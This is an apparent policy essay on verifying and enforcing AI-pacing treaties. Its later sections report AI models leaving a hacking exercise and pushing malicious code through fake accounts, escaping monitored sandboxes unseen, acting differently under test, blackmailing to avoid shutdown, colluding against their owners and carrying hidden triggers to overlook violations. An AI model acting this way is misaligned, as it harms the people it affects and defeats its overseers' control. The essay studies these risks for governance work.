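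Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, and Claude found it. Breaking a small test version had been expected to take about 2^64 steps, but the new attack needed 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions intended for real use were still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but at the expense of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. HAWK's designers, who included researchers at Leiden University (*AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026).

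Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no real system. It still matters for verification because remote evidence is believable only if its signatures are secure. A chip that reports its location signs the message, and an enclave signs its record of which model read which data. A state that could forge these signatures could make a cheating data centre appear compliant. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it in July, but a government that found a similar flaw in a scheme its rival relied on would have good reason to keep it secret.

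Cryptography Engineering considers signatures and other public-key methods more vulnerable than ordinary ciphers, because they depend on a small number of mathematical problems that relatively few people have studied. A monitoring device could protect itself by signing each message with two schemes based on different problems, so that a forger would have to break both. It sends so few messages that the overhead would hardly matter. Designers could also have AI attack every scheme before they adopt it. Anthropic expects such reviews to produce stronger standards. In the case of HAWK, for example, the flaw was found before anyone depended on the scheme.

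The time needed to check results may limit how quickly this happens. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code. In the same announcement, Anthropic described a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Verification designers would do well to prefer solutions that others can test quickly, even if more elegant ones exist.

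### Building the tools in time

Forethought argues that people should speed up protective uses of AI instead of waiting for companies to develop them. When AI is improving fast, getting a protective tool a few months earlier can mean having it before the danger it is meant to address, rather than after. Forethought thinks people can speed up tools with obvious commercial value by only weeks or months, but might speed up neglected ones by many months or even years. Tools for verifying treaties have few paying customers, so they are probably among the neglected ones.

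Forethought suggests collecting specialized data, building good tests, adapting existing models to the task and persuading those who control computing power to reserve some for it. For verification, the most useful data might be recordings of chips' power use and network traffic, both when their operators are honest and when they are trying to cheat. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated verification project at one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, with a defence contract to bring in Nvidia's expertise.

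These projects have a political advantage over restraint, because one country or company can start them without waiting for its rivals. People who doubt that there will ever be a treaty can still support building the tools it would need. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI.

AI can shorten only part of the work, however. Suppose a monitoring device needs 12 months of design and 12 months of manufacturing, testing and installation. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the project still takes more than 13 months. Governments could save more time by ordering parts and agreeing on test sites early. The AI best able to design verification equipment might also be equally good at improving AI, so a developer could use the need for such equipment as an excuse to improve AI. Forethought itself warns that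 coordination tools could help a small group gain power, or make a state's extortion threats more credible.

### Does inspection improve faster than concealment?

AI will help cheaters too. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines threats to the AI that analyses satellite images, drawing on research into patterns that hide objects from aerial detection and into image models secretly trained to make mistakes. A confidential AI inspector has a related weakness. Both sides will want to examine the model before they accept it, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy can search in private for inputs that fool it. A cheating company could keep rewriting its records until its copy no longer detected a violation.

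Inspectors could agree on several models and choose one at random after the company has handed over its records. They can also keep sealed copies of the evidence and re-examine them when better AI is available. Someone who cheats in 2027 would have to fool the analysts of 2029 as well. This should deter a state that fears later exposure, though not one that expects to have AGI by then.

AI probably helps inspectors more than cheaters when a project is large. This is an inference from what each side can change, because no published test has yet pitted AI inspectors against AI concealment over a whole agreement. A cheater can use AI to fake a log, but cannot run 30,000 chips without electricity, and has to keep power readings, network traffic, purchase records and staff statements consistent with the same false story. AI helps inspectors less with small projects, because a few hundred chips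 in an ordinary office produce little evidence to analyse.

### Which jobs need an aligned AI?

A narrow tool that counts cooling units or estimates power use has no goals to misalign, and people can measure how often it fails, for example by planting fake violations in the data. If the tool catches all 300 planted violations, inspectors can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. They learn much less about methods of cheating that nobody thought to include. A general-purpose AI could also recognize the test and behave well only during it.

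When an AI is the designer, its alignment matters less as long as people can fully check the results. If a misaligned AI wrote a valid proof or found a real flaw in a signature scheme, the result would still be useful. Hardware is riskier because a capable AI might hide a weakness in a chip design that human reviewers would miss.

The confidential inspector's alignment matters most when it answers loosely worded questions. It sees evidence that nobody on the other side may see, so a false "no" could go undiscovered. It might also have to judge AI systems much like itself. Each side could supply its own model, and human inspectors could step in whenever the two models disagreed. That would be closer to past practice, since Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral verification arrangements. But two models can make the same mistake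 or be misaligned in the same way, and their agreement would then look like proof of compliance.

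## Whether rival states could trust an AI that polices their agreement

AI tools can help governments find violations, but governments would still have to decide who had cheated and what to do about it. Under a bolder proposal, an aligned AI would monitor both sides, judge whether either had broken the agreement, and perhaps impose the penalty itself. This could ease the commitment problem that Fearon describes, because neither state would depend on its rival's promises or on anyone's willingness to carry out, years later, a threat that would also hurt them. But both states would have to trust the AI, and by late 2026 nobody had a reliable way to show that a capable AI deserved that trust.

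### How an AI could preserve an agreement

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed purpose, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. They use "lock-in" to mean that an important, previously uncertain feature of the long-term future becomes largely settled. They say much more about what would be feasible than about what is likely.

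Treaties often fail because later officials dispute what the words meant. An AGI could store the text together with a mind that can interpret it in cases nobody foresaw. Digital error correction would keep copies of both accurate, and keeping copies in many places would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

The institution would also have to keep the same goals while its AI systems learned new things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh, unaltered copy of the original AI for important decisions, frequently resetting or re-testing the others, and taking a majority vote among copies with slightly different experiences. If each of five copies had an independent 5% chance of having drifted from its original goals, the chance that at least three had drifted would be about 0.1%. The vote would not protect against a flaw that all five copies have had since training.

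Finally, the institution would need enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and let it defend itself. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to prevent them from building forbidden weapons or a rival institution.

The case for preserving the agreement's meaning is strong, but the rest of the argument assumes aligned AI and an institution with uncontested power, and two rival states have neither. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment, though they suspect that enough time and effort would produce a solution. An institution with uncontested power would be close to a world government, far more than the United States and China would need to check each other's data centres. The argument is also largely theoretical, and no institution of this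 kind exists to test it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a proponent of the lock-in idea described an earlier treatment of it, which drew on informal notes by Riedel, as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied how rivals might cooperate without an outside enforcer. In his model, each player writes a program that acts for them and can read the other program's code before choosing. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a simple case in which two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. They score 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0.

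Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player scores 2. A player who switches to a program that always defects scores only 1, because the code no longer matches and the other program defects too. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

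If two programs cooperate only when their code matches, adding a harmless comment to one makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove, from the other's code, that the other will cooperate with them. These programs can cooperate even when their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

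Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a formal system can prove X if it can prove that a proof of X would make X true. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of X existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can also prove X, and the programs find that proof and cooperate.

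A program can also simulate its opponent instead of looking for a proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program's code and copies its choice. If that probability is 5%, two such programs always cooperate, after about 20 runs on average. With three players, however, each run can start two more, and the simulations may multiply without end. A treaty with many members would need a more complicated design.

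Open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when each program can read the other's code. Two governments that let such programs control their AI development would still have to choose cooperative ones. They would also have to confirm that each program controlled all of its country's AI chips, which takes ordinary inspection.

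### Why a neural network offers less transparency

The programs in these examples are short enough for people to analyse. A modern AI is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Two governments could each hold a copy of all those numbers and check that they were running the same network. They would then know that nobody had swapped the AI, but they still could not prove what it would do in a new situation.

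Researchers have made progress in interpreting neural networks, but they have lowered their immediate ambitions. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding the networks and now puts more effort into research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some newer methods examine a model's internal activity directly and may catch reasoning it doesn't write down. That would help inspectors, but it falls well short of proving that the AI will always enforce a treaty fairly.

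### Testing whether the AI is aligned

Without such a proof, governments would have to rely heavily on tests, and the AI may know that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

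Suppose a treaty AI commits no violation in 1,000 tests. If it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the parties can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if they can count only the 40 tests in which the AI did not consider that it might be being tested, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. The second calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since an AI can suspect a test and still behave normally.

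Anthropic's results leave unclear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

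It can make behaviour worse, as an incident in July 2026 showed. The UK institute had given an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

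Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A treaty AI with the same fault might treat a real crisis as an exercise. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of testing. Rival governments would probably find it even harder to agree on how to interpret such results.

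People could monitor the AI while it works, but this is becoming harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

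The UK institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had no safeguards, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs. The institute considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist also expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026).

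### Does good behaviour carry over to a new job?

An AI policing a treaty would face situations that nobody could fully rehearse, such as accusing a nuclear-armed government of cheating. Its training would have to hold up in situations very different from the examples it was trained on, and Anthropic's findings on whether training can do this are mixed.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a *person* facing a dilemma, worked just as well and also improved behaviour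 in a separate audit.

Training directly on situations like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in other audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They also found more misbehaviour when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the effects of training are partly tied to a familiar character, the same network might behave worse when governments call it a treaty inspector.

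In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier successes, since some methods generalize much better than others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, give further grounds for hope. AI systems working as researchers found ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, and the best methods also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and a treaty AI might fail in a way that no existing test covers.

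### Whose side is it on?

A country might also sabotage the AI by secretly training it to overlook that country's violations whenever its records contained a certain phrase. If the phrase were six words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10^24 possibilities, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 30 billion years. Inspectors would be more likely to discover the sabotage by examining the training data or the network's internal activity, or by hearing about it from an informant.

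Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate danger and rates the risk as low in the company's own models. Anthropic can investigate its own staff and training process, but a rival government would need similar access to reach the same conclusion. Outside testers do not always get even ordinary access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released the model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so. A treaty would therefore have to make access compulsory. METR's review found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, which suggests that even compulsory access might not settle the question.

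### The enforcer has to exist first

An AI that could judge unforeseen cases and outwit a government trying to deceive it might be close to AGI. Building it would then involve the work that the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans most training above 10^24 FLOP, so a powerful new treaty AI would need an exemption. The team with the exemption could cause the catastrophe by accident, and each country would have a good excuse to race towards AGI.

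*AGI and Lock-in* does not solve this problem, because it assumes AGI is already available. It explains how people who had aligned an AGI might stop others from building dangerous ones, but not how rival states would reach that point safely.

Governments could instead use a model that already exists. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If that is right, an older model that researchers have studied for years may be safer than a new one. Yudkowsky argued that an AI weak enough to be harmless could not stop everyone else from building AGI. An AI that polices a treaty would need less power than one that had to stop everyone by itself, since the governments would already control the chips and could enforce its findings. However, it might miss violations that a state hid with the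 help of a much stronger AI, so the agreement would have to stop development before any state built one.

### An enforcer that nobody can remove

A state that planned to cheat would first try to disable the AI, so the AI would have to withstand an attack by a government. Protecting it against such an attack would also make it difficult to remove if something went wrong. An off-switch shared by the United States and China would have the same voting problem as shared control over chips. If either country could use the switch alone, a cheater could turn the AI off, and if both had to agree, a country that the AI wrongly favoured could keep it on.

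Even a perfectly obedient AI could lock in a bad rule. It might keep enforcing a compute limit long after better training methods had made the limit too weak. A permanent ban on AGI could become too strict if researchers found a safe way to build it and the AI still stopped them.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, the United States and China each rely on an advanced AI without realizing that it is misaligned. The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty and design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Both countries replace their AI chips with tamper-evident ones that run only Consensus-1 or its successors, while representatives of each side watch. International tension eases, but Consensus-1 serves the goals of the AIs that designed it and eventually wipes out humanity.

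The story identifies a gap in the verification scheme. The inspectors correctly confirm which AI is running on the chips, but they are looking for cheating by the other country, and nobody notices that both countries' AI systems are cheating their owners. The story is not evidence that this is likely.

An enforcer's powers could also grow beyond its original job. A reader's comment under *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, about a related fictional scenario, describes a Consensus-1 that rules Earth, limits two other AI systems to 25% and 50% of the resources in space, and enforces property rights with robotic police.

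### Making the proposal safer

*Joint training* would make a secret loyalty harder to add if experts from both countries supervised every stage. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models with identical alignment training at the end could adopt different values because of documents the researchers had used in an earlier stage, so supervision would have to start early. But joint training would not prevent accidental misalignment, and each country would learn a great deal about how the other builds advanced AI. The states might also start a new race by training a more capable model than either already had.

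If several independent models judged each case, a single biased one could not decide it. The United States, China and a third country could each supply a model, and at least two would have to agree that a violation had occurred. But models from different developers can share faults, and Järviniemi and colleagues found some faults similar to Mythos 5's in other companies' models. Misaligned models might also cooperate against the governments, as in *AI 2027*. The reasoning behind program equilibrium would help them do this if they could read each other's workings well enough.

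Governments could limit the AI to narrow tasks, such as estimating how much computing a data centre has done. This is the best answer to the timing problem, because such tools can work before anyone builds AGI. They would also have little power to take over. But governments would still have to judge doubtful cases and impose penalties, so the agreement would lose much of the independence that made an AI enforcer attractive.

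Having humans decide on penalties would prevent a mistaken AI from starting a war by itself. Trump and Xi's agreement that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own follows a similar principle. But officials would need to see the underlying evidence, or they might simply approve whatever the AI recommended. Human control also brings back the commitment problem, since leaders may refuse to impose a penalty that would hurt their own country.

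*Expiry dates* would give governments a way out of a bad arrangement. The chips running the AI could stop unless both governments renewed its licence every year, when they could also correct outdated rules. To keep a cheater from exploiting this, monitoring should continue after either government refuses to renew, for longer than the breakout time. If a country could build AGI three months after it began to cheat, six months of further monitoring would give its rival some time to respond. Officials would have to control the licences through hardware that the AI could not alter. An expiry date still might not stop a misaligned AI that could copy itself to other computers before its licence ran out.

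## Whether enforcement itself depends on persuasion

Some people object that persuasion and enforcement are not real alternatives, because enforcement works only while enough people believe in it. An inspector can ignore a suspicious power reading, an officer can refuse to shut down a data centre, and voters can elect a government that repeals the law authorising inspections and shutdowns. If they are right, a halt to dangerous AI depends on persuasion throughout, and calling persuasion a first step is misleading.

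### Why enforcers have to be convinced

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that government rests "on opinion only", because the many are stronger than the few who govern them. A Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. Fear could not be the foundation of his power, because he could physically threaten very few people himself and could frighten the rest only if others would act for him.

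The same is true of the penalties in the two-state illustration. The penalty there was fixed at 450, but a real penalty consists of what customs officers, judges and perhaps pilots do when ordered to punish a violator. If they obey only because of a threat, someone must be willing to carry out that threat too, and so on. The regress seems to end only with people who act because they think they should.

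Hume also thought a tyrant's power could rest on "the presumed opinion of others". An official who isn't persuaded by an order may still obey it because everyone else seems likely to. In *The republic of beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2019) argues that laws have no effect until they change what people expect of one another. His models include the politicians, judges and bureaucrats who enforce a law as well as the citizens who must follow it. In these models a law can be a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to.

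Suppose a company offers an inspector a bribe worth 20 to overlook a forbidden training run, and the inspector would lose 100 if colleagues exposed the bribe. Refusing is better if the chance of exposure is above 20%, whether or not the inspector thinks AI is dangerous. But if the colleagues take bribes too, nobody exposes anyone, so an honest inspectorate and a corrupt one can both be stable. Inspectors in the honest one police each other, which avoids the need for an endless chain of overseers. Someone still has to create the expectation of honesty, and a scandal could destroy it.

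### Why fewer people have to stay convinced

The objection is right that enforcement depends on belief, but it requires less belief than persuasion alone. Persuasion alone works only if every developer able to build AGI stays convinced, while enforcement works if enough officials do their jobs, which they have reasons to do besides a fear of AI. For example, an inspector who builds a career on finding violations gains nothing from a race to AGI. In a separate essay on the origin of government, Hume observed that private passions often lead officials astray, but that officials ordinarily have "a visible interest" in administering justice impartially.

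Hume also thought that people come to regard a government as rightful because it is old. An institution may therefore gain some of the support it needs by surviving its first years.

Institutions can also delay a reversal until the government no longer wants it. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year, independent of other years, that a government wants to end its restraint. If it can do so at once, the restraint has a 3% chance of lasting ten years. The chance rises to 50% if the government must want this two years in a row before it can act, and to 84% if it must want it three years in a row. Real political moods often last longer than a year, so the benefit would be smaller. The treaty draft's notice period for leaving creates this kind of delay for governments that follow the rules.

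### Legitimacy and the fear of punishment

An authority is legitimate in the psychological sense if people believe they ought to obey it. In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (2006) found that people obey more because of this belief than because they fear punishment. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a later review of research on crime, concluded that punishment deters, but usually only weakly. The perceived chance of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. In a review of studies on drug laws, for example, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

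That figure compares people who all live under drug laws, so it doesn't show that abolishing punishment would barely change drug use. Governments and companies may also calculate more carefully than most individuals do. Tyler notes that deterrence works better against crimes committed for money, such as burglary, than against crimes of passion, and building AGI for profit is closer to the first kind. Legitimacy that leads 95% of people to obey willingly is a great success in policing, but with AGI the remaining 5% may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

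The research casts doubt on one result of the two-state illustration, that a penalty of 450 could deter cheating with only a 10% chance of detection. Tyler cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If this is also true of leaders, harsher penalties are a poor substitute for better inspections.

Legitimacy also makes violations easier to detect, because people are more likely to report crimes when they think the authorities deserve their help. Several proposed ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, including interviews and whistleblower programmes, depend on this kind of help from company staff.

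### Whether verification should come first

Building institutions to restrain AI need not wait until leaders are persuaded that it is dangerous, because a reliable way to check on rivals makes them easier to persuade. Suppose a government in the two-state illustration thinks there is a 15% chance that its rival will hold back. It will hold back itself only if it puts the risk of catastrophe at about 26% or more. If inspections raise that estimate of the rival to 60%, a risk of about 13% is enough. Verification would halve the risk that persuaders have to establish, without any new argument about AI.

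The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 came about in a similar way. Public fear had already created pressure for a halt, and the experts' report on detection made a halt easier to agree to. Amodei also put verification first in his plan, though he said the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Verification requires some persuasion first, because somebody has to agree to pay for the equipment and let the inspectors in. But persuading a government to fund a monitoring device is much easier than persuading it to give up AGI.

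In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would make use of public alarm, which might fade while engineers were still testing verification devices. But it requires American leaders who are already convinced, and China would have trouble confirming that research inside the companies had stopped.

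Persuasion and institutions can also develop together. Amodei proposes a law requiring developers to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if developers kept it up. Both estimates are very uncertain. These delays are small, but Lifland also sees value in practising the technique. Before a legislature has to write the rule, a trial could show evaluators how a company might get round it.

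Building institutions gradually works only if they grow faster than the danger. If AI is about to automate its own development, delaying each model by a few weeks may not leave enough time for the next step. The best order therefore depends on how near AGI is, but work on verification can begin immediately under any of these plans because it needs the least agreement.

### Enforcement without consent

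A group with very powerful AI might try to avoid needing others' consent by shutting down every other project itself. Critch objected mainly to the fear such a plan would create beforehand, but the group would also have to make the shutdown last.

If new computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, factories will produce as much in the next nine months as in all the years before. So even if the group destroyed every AI chip in the world, surviving factories could replace them in about nine months. The group would also have to disable the factories and keep watch for as long as the danger lasted.

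Critics expect governments to treat the group as an enemy if it destroyed their property. The governments would attack it, rebuild their data centres under military protection and race harder than before. To survive, the group would need to hold off every army in the world, which would in effect make it a world government. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned AGI.

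Defenders of unilateral action reply that, even allowing for the hostility, one capable group is far more likely to act than all the major governments are to agree. They also suggest that AI might find gentler means, such as propaganda that turns people against AI development. But a group being likely to act does not make the result likely to last, and propaganda would again depend on opinions that fade. Writing about policing, Tyler says that an authority with enough power and surveillance can get immediate compliance without public support, but then has to maintain this approach indefinitely.

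AI could also undermine Hume's argument. Hume assumed that rulers need human guards, who can refuse an order. Obedient AI systems could do the guards' work, and a ruler who controlled them would need to persuade almost no one. Enforcement without consent would then be much more feasible, and much harder to end if the ruler abused it.

### Who should set the pace?

When the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, critics asked why those companies should set the pace. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails. But in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he objects to letting a "cartel" of dominant companies write the rules and set the speed of progress for the whole world. His main precedent is from 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit-rating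 firms without publishing how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The firms took payment from the companies whose securities they rated, and later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports Gomez's warning that the result could concentrate power even further, with a few laboratories in one country setting limits for everyone. Gomez has an interest in the outcome too, since rules that favoured larger competitors would hurt his company, Cohere. But his precedent shows how official approval can protect established firms without making them careful.

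Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks Amodei sincerely fears AI but puts commercial ambition first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that these fears had not led Amodei to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also rejects comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because banks admit supervisors only when the law compels them to, under threat of heavy fines. He argues that evaluators will depend on the AI industry if it pays them well, and will soon apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what the people around them earn. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

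METR's severe review of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that evaluators can stay critical, but METR had no power to make the company act on it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf proposes that governments make companies legally liable when their AI hacks someone, and enforce that liability strictly. Companies would then slow down to avoid ruinous penalties, without having to agree on a pace among themselves. Liability is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe so severe that no court would remain to award damages.

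Competition law already restricts what AI companies can agree on. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, over an alleged agreement to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from this law "a ruse".

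The law can also discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that American competition policy could allow joint safety testing and information sharing without giving up its core principles. A joint limit on the speed of development would be harder to allow, because cartels also work by limiting output. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel will form, because Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to join one and technology executives are so competitive. If Hoffman is right, a voluntary slowdown is also less likely.

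### Limits on the enforcing power

The same worry applies to governments. Whoever can switch off the world's large data centres can also decide which companies, countries and political opponents may use advanced AI. But leaving compute uncontrolled would not spread power evenly either. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and running it takes so much compute. He favours rules that leave room for open-weight models. The rules could also exempt less capable models, which would protect smaller developers until they caught up.

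Shared control over shutdowns protects against abuse only if the parties have different interests. In July 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* recommended that leading democracies accept the AI companies' offer to develop common standards, but only if governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

Courts can protect a developer from an arbitrary order, but a lawsuit may take longer than a training run. A law could let an agency stop a run immediately but make the order lapse after 30 days unless a judge confirmed it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government this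 power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

A limited mandate would let the agency count chips and stop training above the agreed limit, but would not let it control what people write with AI or exempt its own government's projects. Without a rule against such exemptions, the enforcer could end up the only one still building AGI.

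Expiry clauses force the enforcer to keep winning support, but they make a ban somewhat less durable. A ban that needed renewal every five years, with a 90% chance of renewal each time, would have a 73% chance of lasting 20 years. Legislators could instead let only the most intrusive powers expire, such as reading employees' messages, and keep the ban and the chip inspections in force until someone repealed them.

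### When enforcement strengthens consent

Many people are willing to follow a rule if others do, and enforcement can reassure them that others will. The same is true of governments in an assurance game.

Penalties can also weaken the sense of obligation. Tyler cites the study "A Fine is a Price", in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they had paid for the extra time. An AI company might similarly treat a fine as the price of breaking the rules, but it could not treat an order to stop training that way.

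Fair treatment seems to reduce this conflict. In Tyler's account, people accept an authority more readily if it hears their side, applies its rules consistently, explains its decisions and treats them with respect. In one trial, police officers trained in these principles heavily patrolled high-crime areas, and crime fell and the public's view of the police improved. For an AI agreement, this suggests inspecting American and Chinese sites under identical rules and letting the accused reply before any penalty is imposed. Otherwise each penalty could confirm Chinese suspicions about the purpose of the rules.

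Tyler also describes a spiral in which leaders expect too much from punishment, alienate the people they need, and respond to the disappointing results with harsher punishment, which costs less than better surveillance but does not work. Governments facing weak compliance would usually do better to improve detection first. They may not have that choice if a violator is weeks away from AGI, when stopping the project matters more than keeping the violator's goodwill.
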